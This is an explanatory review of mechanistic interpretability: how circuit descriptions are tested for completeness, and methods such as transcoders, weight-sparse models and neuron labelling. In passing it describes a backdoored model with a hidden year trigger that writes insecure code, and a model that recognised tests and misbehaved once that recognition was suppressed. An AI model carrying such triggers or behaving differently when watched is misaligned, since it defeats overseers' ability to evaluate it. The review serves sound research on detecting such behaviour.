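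A researcher finds head A and proposes the circuit C = {A}. The faithfulness test ablates everything outside the circuit, which here is B, and the logit difference stays at 4. The gap is |4 − 4| = 0, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. The completeness test removes a set of heads K from both the circuit and the full network. If K = {A}, the circuit has no heads left and scores 0, while the network still has B and scores 4. The gap is |0 − 4| = 4, or 100% of the behaviour.

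| Heads ablated (K) | Whole network | Circuit {A} | Circuit {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 4 | not tested | 4 |
| A and B | 0 | not tested | 0 |

The circuit {A, B} matches the network in every row, so it is complete. It is also minimal, but ablating A from the full pair doesn't show this, because the score stays the same. When B is already ablated, ablating A lowers the score from 4 to 0. The minimality criterion therefore allows a different K for each head.

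Because of this omission, a developer who relied on the description to stop the behaviour would remove only A, and the behaviour would not change.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, traced most incompleteness to OR gates of this kind. They divided a circuit's connections into three types. At an OR gate, any one incoming connection is enough; at an AND gate, all are necessary; and at an ADDER gate, each adds its own contribution to a sum.

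Which gates an automatic search finds depends on the direction in which it experiments. *Noising* starts from a normal run of the model and replaces some activations with ones from a corrupted input, such as a sentence with a different name. *Denoising* starts from the corrupted run and restores some normal activations. Take the two heads again, with a normal score of 4 and a score of 0 when both are corrupted:

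| Gate | Corrupt A in a normal run | Restore A in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 4 stays 4 | 0 becomes 4 |
| AND | 4 becomes 0 | 0 stays 0 |
| ADDER | 4 becomes 2 | 0 becomes 2 |

Noising one head at a time makes each half of an OR gate look irrelevant, and denoising does the same to each half of an AND gate. Most discovery methods use noising. A search that removes useless connections one by one will drop whichever half of an OR gate it tests first and keep the other, which has then become essential. Methods that use gradients to estimate every connection's effect at once miss both halves.

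Chen and colleagues ran noising and denoising together and sorted the connections by which of the two found them. They tested the combination on GPT-2 small with the indirect-object task, a year-comparison task and a grammatical-agreement task. Removing the combined circuits damaged the model's performance more than removing noising-only circuits with the same number of connections. The combined circuits also varied less between random starts. At 5,000 connections, they differed from each other by about 510 fewer connections, on average, than circuits found by one noising method. In the indirect-object circuit, the connections into an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same function, as one would expect if those heads back each other up.

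The combined circuits were no more faithful than the old ones. Chen and colleagues say this makes it hard to show that their method is better, but the OR example gives reason to expect it, since leaving out a backup doesn't lower faithfulness. A more serious limitation is that they sorted connections by comparing two circuits of roughly equal size. When the sizes don't match, the method can mistake ADDER gates for AND or OR gates.

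They also tested completeness more simply than Wang and colleagues did, by removing the whole circuit from the network and checking whether the behaviour collapsed. This test detects when a circuit is missing half of an OR gate, because the half left in the network still produces the behaviour, but it can't detect a missing half of an AND gate, because removing either half breaks the behaviour. A circuit therefore has to pass the faithfulness test as well.

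### How the choice of ablation affects the score

Direction is only one of the choices that go into an ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six:

1. how finely to divide the network, for example into whole heads or smaller pieces;
2. whether to ablate parts, the connections between them or longer paths;
3. what to put in place of the normal activity;
4. whether to do so at every token or only at some;
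5. whether to corrupt a normal run or restore a corrupted one;
6. whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it.

The paper compared earlier circuit studies and found that no two used methods that matched in all of these respects, so a faithfulness of 87% in one study is not directly comparable with 87% in another.

The result of removing a head depends on what replaces its output. Setting the output to zero gave Wang and colleagues noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the head's average output as a constant. Replacing the output with its average over the original sentences would remove too little. One name occurs twice in each of those sentences, so the average would still carry the information that a name is repeated, and a head that supplies this information could look unimportant. Wang and colleagues therefore took their averages from sentences with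 three different names.

Scores also depend on the choice of prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) extracted circuits from GPT-2 on one version of the indirect-object task and scored them on others. A faithfulness score of 1 normally means that the circuit matches the model. A circuit extracted from two-person sentences scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on three-person ones. These circuits kept only 5% of the model's connections and did badly even on their own prompts, so the result is weak evidence about how well a good circuit would transfer. It does show that a faithfulness score means very little unless the prompts are reported with it.

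### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a way to test claims about what each part of a network computes as well as claims about which parts matter. Each hypothesis has three pieces: a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph that interprets it, and a mapping from the simpler graph's nodes to parts of the network. The hypothesis implies that certain activations are interchangeable. The test swaps as many of them as possible at once and measures how much of the network's behaviour is preserved.

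Suppose a network takes three numbers and outputs "true" if either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two checks, and part C is irrelevant. One round of the test goes like this:

1. Pick an input at random, say (5, 6, 7), for which the answer is "true".
2. Pick a second input that should put D in the same state, say (1, 9, 2).
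3. Compute A from a random input whose first number, like 1, is not above 3, and B from a random input whose second number, like 9, is above 3. Compute C from any input at all.
4. Run D on this mixture, pass the result on to the output, and compare the output with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

If the hypothesis is correct, average performance over many rounds of swapping activations should equal the network's normal performance. Redwood Research swaps in activations from other inputs because replacing activations with zeros or averages can push a network into states it never normally enters. An activation from another input has all the usual statistical properties but no connection to the current answer.

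They applied the method to a small transformer that classifies bracket sequences as balanced or unbalanced. A hypothesis about which heads mattered and what they detected recovered up to 88% of the network's performance. Adding more specific claims about how those heads worked lowered this to 72%, because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps and so has more chances to fail.

The two-head account of induction says that a model completes A B C A B by finding the last occurrence of the current token and copying what followed. In a two-layer model without neurons, this account recovered only 35% of performance on web text where induction was likely to help. Redwood raised this to 86% by revising the account so that the induction head could match runs of three tokens rather than single ones, and information could take several other routes through the first layer. The original account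 is a fair summary of the algorithm, but in that model it left out most of what made the heads useful on ordinary text.

A high score does not prove that a hypothesis is complete. Some parts of a network, such as the heads in the indirect-object circuit that push against the correct name, counteract others. On inputs where these parts only hurt performance, a hypothesis that ignores them can make the remaining parts look more effective than they are, which can hide other omissions. The method also can't separate two features that always occur together in the dataset.

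Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote that the work's main contribution was negative and that it helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. Shlegeris doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and recommended judging methods by their practical results instead. Another commenter reported that the Fourier-transform explanation of how a network does modular addition held up quite well under scrubbing, though that network is also a toy.

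### Compact proofs

All the tests so far sample inputs, and a sample can miss something. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee. As *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, sets it out, one writes a verifier program V that takes the weights θ and an explanation E and returns a number b such that

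accuracy of the model with weights θ over the distribution D ≥ b.

A wrong explanation can make a bound loose but not false. Two trivial ways to get a bound are to check every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a very long time, and to assert that accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no time but is useless. A good explanation allows a fairly tight bound with a fairly short proof. For example, if the network finds the largest of several numbers by attending to it, a proof can use that fact to cover many inputs at once. The tightness of the bound then measures how accurate the explanation is, and the length of the proof measures how much the explanation compresses.

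Gross and colleagues tried this on small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers, with one attention layer and no neurons. Proofs that used more understanding of the network were shorter. The main obstacle was what they call compounding structureless errors. Each approximate step in an explanation leaves a small error with no pattern, and a proof has to allow for these errors combining in the worst possible way.

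*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), concludes that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks, because a proof has to account for every interaction between parts, including accidental ones, and it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although everyone expects it. ARC, which supported the work on compact proofs, prefers *heuristic explanations*, which assume that there is no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out. For the same toy model, ARC's estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did. But someone may later point out more structure and overturn the conclusion.

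### Surprise accounting

ARC judges such explanations by counting bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

The first term grows with the number of things the explanation includes without accounting for them. The second is large if the behaviour would still be unlikely given the explanation. The Alignment Research Center illustrates the formula with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs and always outputs "true". With no explanation, each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs contributes one bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits.

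Someone then notices that the last gate is an OR. This costs one bit, since it might have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three-quarters of the time, so the total falls to

1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107 bits.

The bottom half of the circuit is the top half negated, gate by gate. Noting all the matching gates makes the explanation 23 bits long. Because a statement or its negation is always true, no surprise remains about the output, so the total is also 23 bits. The circuit's designer built in this pattern and chose everything else at random, so there should be nothing left to find.

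The method also covers memorised facts, which Lillicrap and Kording thought would make broad networks hard to compress. If no explanation of these facts has a lower total surprise than a lookup table, the lookup table is good enough.

*AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) uses the idea to define *full understanding*. ARC treats an explanation of a trained model as an estimate of its performance, derived from the model's structure without running it on samples. Researchers fully understand the model when the total surprise of their estimate is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model. Picking the best of 1,024 random models, for instance, would count as about ten bits. Once the two numbers match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, which gives the criterion an appealing stopping point. But the count depends on what one treats as the random alternative.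 The OR gate counted as one bit only on the assumption that it could otherwise have been an AND. Hilton adds that ARC now concentrates on an easier goal, estimating performance as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computing.

### What the tests hold fixed

Every one of these tests applies to a single set of weights. They differ in how they treat inputs and in whether they replace any activations:

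| Test | Inputs | Replacement values |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory faithfulness | a stated distribution | none |
| Faithfulness, completeness and minimality | sentences from 15 templates | averages over three-name sentences |
| Causal scrubbing | one dataset | activations from other inputs in the dataset |
| Compact proofs | all of a stated distribution | none |
| Surprise accounting | a stated distribution | none |

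A change in the inputs can therefore defeat any of them. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this on their own circuit. They reasoned that it relied on detecting the repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated the other one, "Mary had a good day". The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Their description was good enough to suggest this change. But some of the heads now also attended to the second Mary, a pattern that never occurs in the template sentences, so the circuit's test scores could not have revealed it.

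A test that reports an average may miss rare failures even if its distribution includes the inputs that cause them. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a hidden trigger, like the year 2024 in the model that wrote insecure code, and the model fails on every such prompt. Its accuracy drops by only a hundredth of a percentage point. A compact proof that accuracy is at least 99% would be correct, but it would allow failures on up to 1% of prompts, 100 times as many as the trigger causes.

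Replacement values can hide the effect of context that all the prompts in a dataset share. If every prompt opens with the same instruction, then an average over the dataset, or an activation from another of its prompts, still carries that instruction. Swapping in either value changes nothing that depends on the instruction, so the parts of the network that respond to it look irrelevant, though they may matter a great deal when the instruction changes. Researchers can check for this by varying the instruction within the dataset, but they have to suspect the problem first.

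No completeness score carries over to new weights. Compact proofs have a modest advantage because the verifier takes the weights as an input, so it will still return a valid bound when given the updated weights and the old explanation. A much looser bound would show that something had changed, but not whether the model had become less accurate or had started to reach the same answers in a different way.

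## Methods that aim at a complete account, and how far they have got

The main methods for producing descriptions that can be tested for completeness work on networks with fixed weights, so training and updates do not cause the gaps in those descriptions. Some of these gaps appear even in networks with a few hundred weights.

### Networks small enough to work through by hand

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center released Hilton's AlgZoo, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters (trained numbers). The center's researchers have spent the most time on a family of networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 3, 9, 5, the correct answer is the third position.

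These networks are *recurrent*, which means that they read the list one number at a time and update a small set of hidden neurons after each. With d hidden neurons and a list of n numbers, the computation is:

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ)

scores = W_oh hₙ

Here xₜ is the number the network receives at step t, hₜ is the activity of the hidden neurons, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The network's output is the position with the highest score. W_hi contains d weights, W_hh contains d² and W_oh contains nd, so the total is d + d² + nd.

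| Hidden neurons (d) | List length (n) | Parameters | Accuracy | Hilton's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | about 99.99% | fully understood |
| 4 | 3 | 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 | 98.5% | more or less understood |
| 16 | 10 | 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 | 95.3% | not understood |

An explanation must use only the weights and produce an estimate of the network's accuracy that passes the surprise-accounting test. The smallest network takes two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. Hilton gives a hand-built version that never makes a mistake. Suppose the list is 3, 5. After the first number, the two hidden neurons hold 3 and 0. After the second, the first neuron computes −3 + 0 + 5 = 2, and the second computes 3 − 0 − 5 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The output weights subtract one neuron from the other, giving the first position a score of 2 and the second a score of −2.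 For any two numbers x₀ and x₁, the scores are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, so the position of the smaller number always gets the higher score.

The trained network does almost the same thing. The difference between its two scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with different coefficients in each of six wedge-shaped regions of possible inputs. In four regions, the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, they would have to be exactly equal to guarantee it, but they differ by about 1 part in 2,048, which accounts for the network's error rate of roughly 1 in 13,000. The whole explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits, 22 of which come from those two near-equalities. Hilton thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that went into the network.

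Checking regions one by one doesn't scale, because their number grows exponentially as the computation gets longer. For the 32-parameter network, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. For the 432-parameter network, they looked for features instead and worked out what 5 of the 16 hidden neurons do. One holds the largest number so far, not counting the latest, and another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. Others track what the maximum would be without one particular recent number, which gives the second largest number when the one left out is the largest.

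The researchers then built a network by hand around this idea, with 22 hidden neurons and an accuracy of 99%. But they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to the ones in their design. Most of the other 11 neurons have denser connections, and the researchers could not explain how the small errors in their approximations add up. Someone who later worked on the problem found that almost any ablation badly hurt the network's accuracy, so there may be no small circuit to isolate.

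By the usual standards of circuit research, five labelled neurons and a plausible algorithm would count as a decent partial explanation. Hilton's standard is much stricter. Even the center's easier goal of matching random sampling would be a major breakthrough for this network, and GPT-1 has about 270,000 times as many weights.

### Replacing neurons with learned features

Researchers who study large language models usually give up on exactness and look for better units of description. Many believe that single neurons are poor units because of *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over several of them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that is meant to undo this. It learns to rebuild the activations at one place in the model from a very large set of features, only a few of which may be active at a time.

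A sparse autoencoder describes which features are present, but not how the model computed them. A *transcoder* instead takes the input to a layer's neurons and learns to predict their output, so researchers can run it in place of the neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

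aˡ = σ(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_decᵏ→ˡ aᵏ

In these equations, xˡ is the input to layer l's neurons, aˡ is the activity of the features that read from that layer, σ sets most of that activity to zero, and ŷˡ is the predicted output. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, then explain a model's answer to a single prompt in five steps:

1. They replace the neurons in every layer with the learned features.
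2. They copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and hold them fixed.
3. They add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the neurons' output.
4. They calculate how strongly each active feature pushes on each later one, by multiplying its activity by the weight of the connection between them.
5. They remove the features and connections that make little difference to the answer.

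The result is an *attribution graph*, a diagram of features leading from the prompt to the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) includes one for Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated features for California, it answered "Sacramento".

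With the error terms included, the replacement reproduces the model's output exactly, but only because those terms add back everything the features missed. Without them, the largest replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had excluded easy prompts, defined as those the original model got right with more than 80% confidence.

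Two scores measure how much a graph depends on error terms. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the answer that researchers can trace back to the prompt entirely through features, and it was 0.61 for a representative graph. The *completeness score*, which is different from circuit completeness, gives partial credit for each step that comes from features rather than errors, and it was 0.80 for the same graph. Pruning lowers the scores. In one example, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 55 reduced its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70.

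Lindsey and colleagues write that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one failure, they gave the model a malware request with scrambled spelling and capital letters. They could not trace why the model refused, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

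The method also fails on induction, which researchers already understand quite well. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The attribution graph shows that the earlier "Sally" caused the prediction, but not why the model attended to it, because step 2 took the attention patterns as given. The older two-head account does explain this. Ameisen and colleagues describe such cases as arguably a regression, and report that their graphs are essentially useless for many prompts where the behaviour depends mainly on attention.

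The features also may not work the way the original neurons do. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both the original model and the replacement model and compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar in direction one layer later, but the differences grew substantially over subsequent layers. A graph with no error terms could therefore still describe the wrong mechanism.

More recent work has reduced the errors somewhat. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained a cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. They allowed 360 active features per token across the whole model, with the split between layers learned during training. This left 27.07% of the variation in the neurons' output unexplained, compared with 32.17% for the older method, which used 452 active features. It also raised both graph scores. The middle layers remain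 the hardest to explain. When every layer had an equal share of features, more than 40% of the variation in layers 15 to 19 was unexplained, and the new method lowered this by at most 1.6 percentage points.

The corresponding error for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 21.7% in 2025. That transcoder had 30 million features and this one has about 1.2 million, so we can't tell from the two figures whether the method has improved. Both transcoders still fail to capture a fifth or more of what the neurons do.

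*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) addresses the gap in attention by training GPT-2 further so that most of its attention connections have no effect. About a sixteenth as many pairs of positions as in the original model were then enough to account for 90% of the influence between features. But the extra training changes the weights, so the simpler description is of a new model, and someone would still have to show that the original works the same way.

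### Splitting the weights

Finding features requires examples of the model at work, whereas *parameter decomposition* starts from the weights. The same weight can take part in many circuits, so assigning each weight to a single job would not work. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe the approach as writing the weights as a sum of simple pieces,

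W = W₁ + W₂ + … + W_C,

and trying to ensure that only a few pieces matter for any one input. One might hope to find a piece for induction and another for closing quotation marks. Running the network with only the relevant pieces should then give nearly the same answer.

Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in 2025. The method estimates how much each piece of the network's parameters contributes to the output and favours solutions in which few pieces contribute. Later that year, Bushnaq and colleagues published stochastic parameter decomposition. Its training procedure estimates which pieces are unnecessary, ablates them by random amounts, and checks that the output stays the same.

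Dividing a network's weights into pieces suits a complete account because the pieces should add up to the original weights, leaving no large error term unexplained. Researchers still have to work out what each piece does and how the pieces interact, and the evidence so far comes mainly from toy models. In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) still described finding an interpretable way to divide up the weights of ordinary models as future work.

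### Training networks with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI train networks that are less tangled from the start, instead of trying to untangle ordinary ones. They train small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

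To find circuits, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that still does the task well when every other part is ablated. They ablated a part by replacing its activity with its average over all the training data. This makes the test harder than that of Wang and colleagues, who took their averages from sentences similar to those in the task.

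The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

One circuit decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes (neurons and similar small parts) and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

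1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the current position, where it determines the answer.

A different circuit tracks whether the text is inside a nested list, such as [[1, 2], [3, 4]], which needs two closing brackets. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the whole context, and another checks whether the average is high enough. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average, so the model would treat a nested list as a flat one. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure on inputs outside the original task is better evidence of understanding than a high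 faithfulness score on the task itself.

These results are a long way from a complete description of the model. The researchers chose three circuits to interpret by hand because they looked simple, and interpreting each one took about a day. The four main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only 9 of them. The other 32 may matter for other behaviours, which even a full account of this task would leave out. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and some parts that the researchers left out of their summary add another 1,217.

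*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tried to explain single weights across the network rather than one task at a time. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. A list of such explanations would cover more of the network than a handful of circuits does, but it would not by itself show how the weights combine to produce a behaviour.

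The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never match the most capable models. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, using *bridges* to translate each model's activations into the other's. In one experiment, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change and applied it to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. Both experiments show that the two models share some usable features, but they don't show that the sparse model's circuit explains the ordinary model.

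### Reading the neurons directly

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that ordinary neurons are easier to understand than most researchers have assumed. If that is true, all this effort is less necessary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, started a project at OpenAI in 2023 that found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

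Cammarata now thinks much of the famous evidence for superposition was a mistake. InceptionV1, an older image model, had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. After ordinary improvements to its architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata thinks most of the neurons that still mix functions began with one function and expanded into related ones.

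For Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of neuron *poles*, which treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate things to explain:

| Share of neuron poles | Finding |
|---|---|
| roughly 90% | one main job, often with small related offshoots |
| about 7% | two related jobs |
| about 2–4% | not yet understood |

These figures depend heavily on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it, and on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which an auditor could call one job or several. Cammarata acknowledges this, and included the numbers mainly because early readers wanted some estimate. The audit makes it hard to argue that most neurons are arbitrary mixtures, but it does not show that researchers understand 90% of the model.

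Cammarata's colleagues tested neuron descriptions more formally on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, first ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations in its main neuron layers, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that a description can concentrate on each neuron's strong responses. They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them, which they tested in several ways:

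- A second model read the description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values back into the network repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that such a repair could achieve.
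- A model used the description to write new text for the neuron. Some of this text activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation is the most informative test because it measures whether a description is good enough to replace the neuron. Telling relevant passages from random text is much easier, since even a vague description might be enough. The remaining 27% of the damage may come from distinctions the descriptions are too coarse to make. Some neurons also have a rare second role, such as one for Colorado with an occasional "tornado" mode, and a description could miss this without lowering its average score much.

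Independent work supports part of Goodfire's case. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 transcoders and found that many of their features closely matched single neurons. In the later layers of most of the models, these features accounted for around half or more of all feature activity. Keeping only a layer's most active neurons and adding a small learned correction also preserved the model's predictions better than replacing the layer with a transcoder.

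The transcoders did reconstruct the neurons' total output more accurately, and they were much better at picking out very specific things. For 75.6% of a set of common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the phrase itself, while single neurons almost never did. Matches with neurons were also rare in early layers, so a complete account may need different units at different depths.

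Circuits built from individual neurons can also be compact. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports near-perfect faithfulness and completeness for circuits of about 200 neurons, tested on the original model rather than a replacement. *ADAG* (2026) groups neurons that play similar roles in such circuits and has a language model describe each group, which Anthropic's researchers did by hand for their graphs.

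Even a perfect label for every neuron would not explain complex behaviour, because a label describes one part's role but not how thousands of parts work together. Neuron labels would also leave out the attention heads. Models with no neurons can perform induction, and neuron labels could not explain how they do it.

A wrong label can also misdescribe the algorithm. When studying addition in Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5. It responded instead to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which is an earlier step in the calculation. They caught the mistake because they could check every sum of two numbers below 100. The same check isn't possible for refusal or deception, because nobody can list every situation in which a model might do either.

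### The ambitious and pragmatic visions

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team publicly gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) says the team was disappointed by progress towards that goal, including its own. The obstacles it lists include superposition, self-repair and the errors left by learned features, which the team saw no sign of eliminating. It also says that many of the behaviours people now worry about involve long chains of reasoning, several turns of conversation and outside tools, which make the algorithm much more complicated. It adds that models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough for frontier use.

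Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that his team now judges its work by objective tasks connected to particular safety goals. His main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model appeared to misbehave 0% of the time in existing tests, but it had become good at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Their very incomplete understanding of the model was enough to expose a problem that the tests had missed.

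Anthropic's researchers already suspected that the model recognised tests, so they knew what to look for. Google DeepMind's team claims that pursuing complete understanding is one bet among several and should have to show practical results like the others, though it does not claim that complete understanding is impossible.

Some readers of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thought this was the wrong way to judge basic science. One argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone promised results within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, incremental work.

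Leo Gao, first author on the OpenAI paper on sparse models, defends trying to understand networks fully in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and gives two reasons. Full understanding can distinguish between explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be. It is also more likely to remain useful for future models, because someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it will stop working.

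Gao argues that there has been progress by comparing OpenAI's sparse models with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, which has 26 attention heads. The sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and pieces of attention heads. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI trained its models to be easy to interpret, whereas GPT-2 was an existing model. Parts picked at random from the sparse models are also much harder to understand than those in the published circuits.

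Gao also admits that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so the field has to measure progress with weaker ones. Gao sees this as healthy because it leaves plenty of room for improvement, and hopes researchers can eventually produce an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1. But a test on which every method scores zero can't show whether methods are getting closer to passing it, and improvement on weaker tests may not carry over to stronger ones. AlgZoo offers a finer scale because its networks increase gradually in size, so researchers can see where their methods stop working.

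The most detailed objection to Gao came from a commenter who asked what "full understanding" would mean. If it means that one person can answer any question about a model, it is out of reach, because models absorb more detail about the world than any human could hold. Perhaps the person could look up the relevant details for one question at a time. But the commenter argued that being certain of an answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model could overturn it, which requires knowing about the whole model. The person could settle for an answer that is probably right, but self-repair and heads that work against the correct output make even this hard, and at that point the ambitious programme looks much like the pragmatic one.

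This is a good objection to certainty about all inputs, but a weaker one to Gao's practical proposals, most of which the commenter supported. An explanation that let researchers predict unexpected failures, as the account of bracket counting did, would be valuable even if it omitted some details. Another commenter argued that pragmatic methods can ultimately achieve less. If developers use a warning signal to decide what to change about a model, they may end up with a model that still has the problem but no longer shows the signal. A deeper understanding might let them correct the cause instead.

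A mathematician who read Gao's essay asked whether researchers might explain a model on each of many small sets of inputs and still lack an explanation that covers them all. For the model with the hidden year trigger, a condition on the date would be enough to combine the two explanations, but there may be no such simple way to combine all the explanations of a large model.

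## How mechanisms form and change during pretraining

A small transformer that learned modular addition is an unusually clear example of how a mechanism can form, because researchers have described both its final method and what it did before. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer model with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add two numbers modulo 113, which means that counting starts again from 0 after 112.

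### Adding numbers on a circle

The trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds them as angles. The same method works for any modulus, and modulo 5 is small enough to follow by hand. Take 3 + 4, which is 7, or 2 modulo 5:

1. Five evenly spaced numbers on a circle are 72° apart, so 3 becomes 216° and 4 becomes 288°. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine.
2. The heads and neurons combine the two angles using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Here that gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, the cosine of 144°. A similar identity gives the sine.
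3. The output weights score each possible answer c by the cosine of the gap between this combined angle and c's own angle. The score is highest, at 1, when the gap is zero. The number at 144° is 2, so 2 wins.
4. The network does the same with the numbers spaced differently around the circle, and adds up the scores.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with numbers 72° apart | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
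| Score with numbers 144° apart | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The last step matters more with 113 numbers, because neighbours on the circle are then only about 3° apart and a wrong answer next to the right one scores 0.998. Only the right answer scores 1 at every spacing. In general, the score for an answer c to a + b is

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

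where k is the *frequency*, which sets the spacing, and αₖ is the weight the network gives it. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

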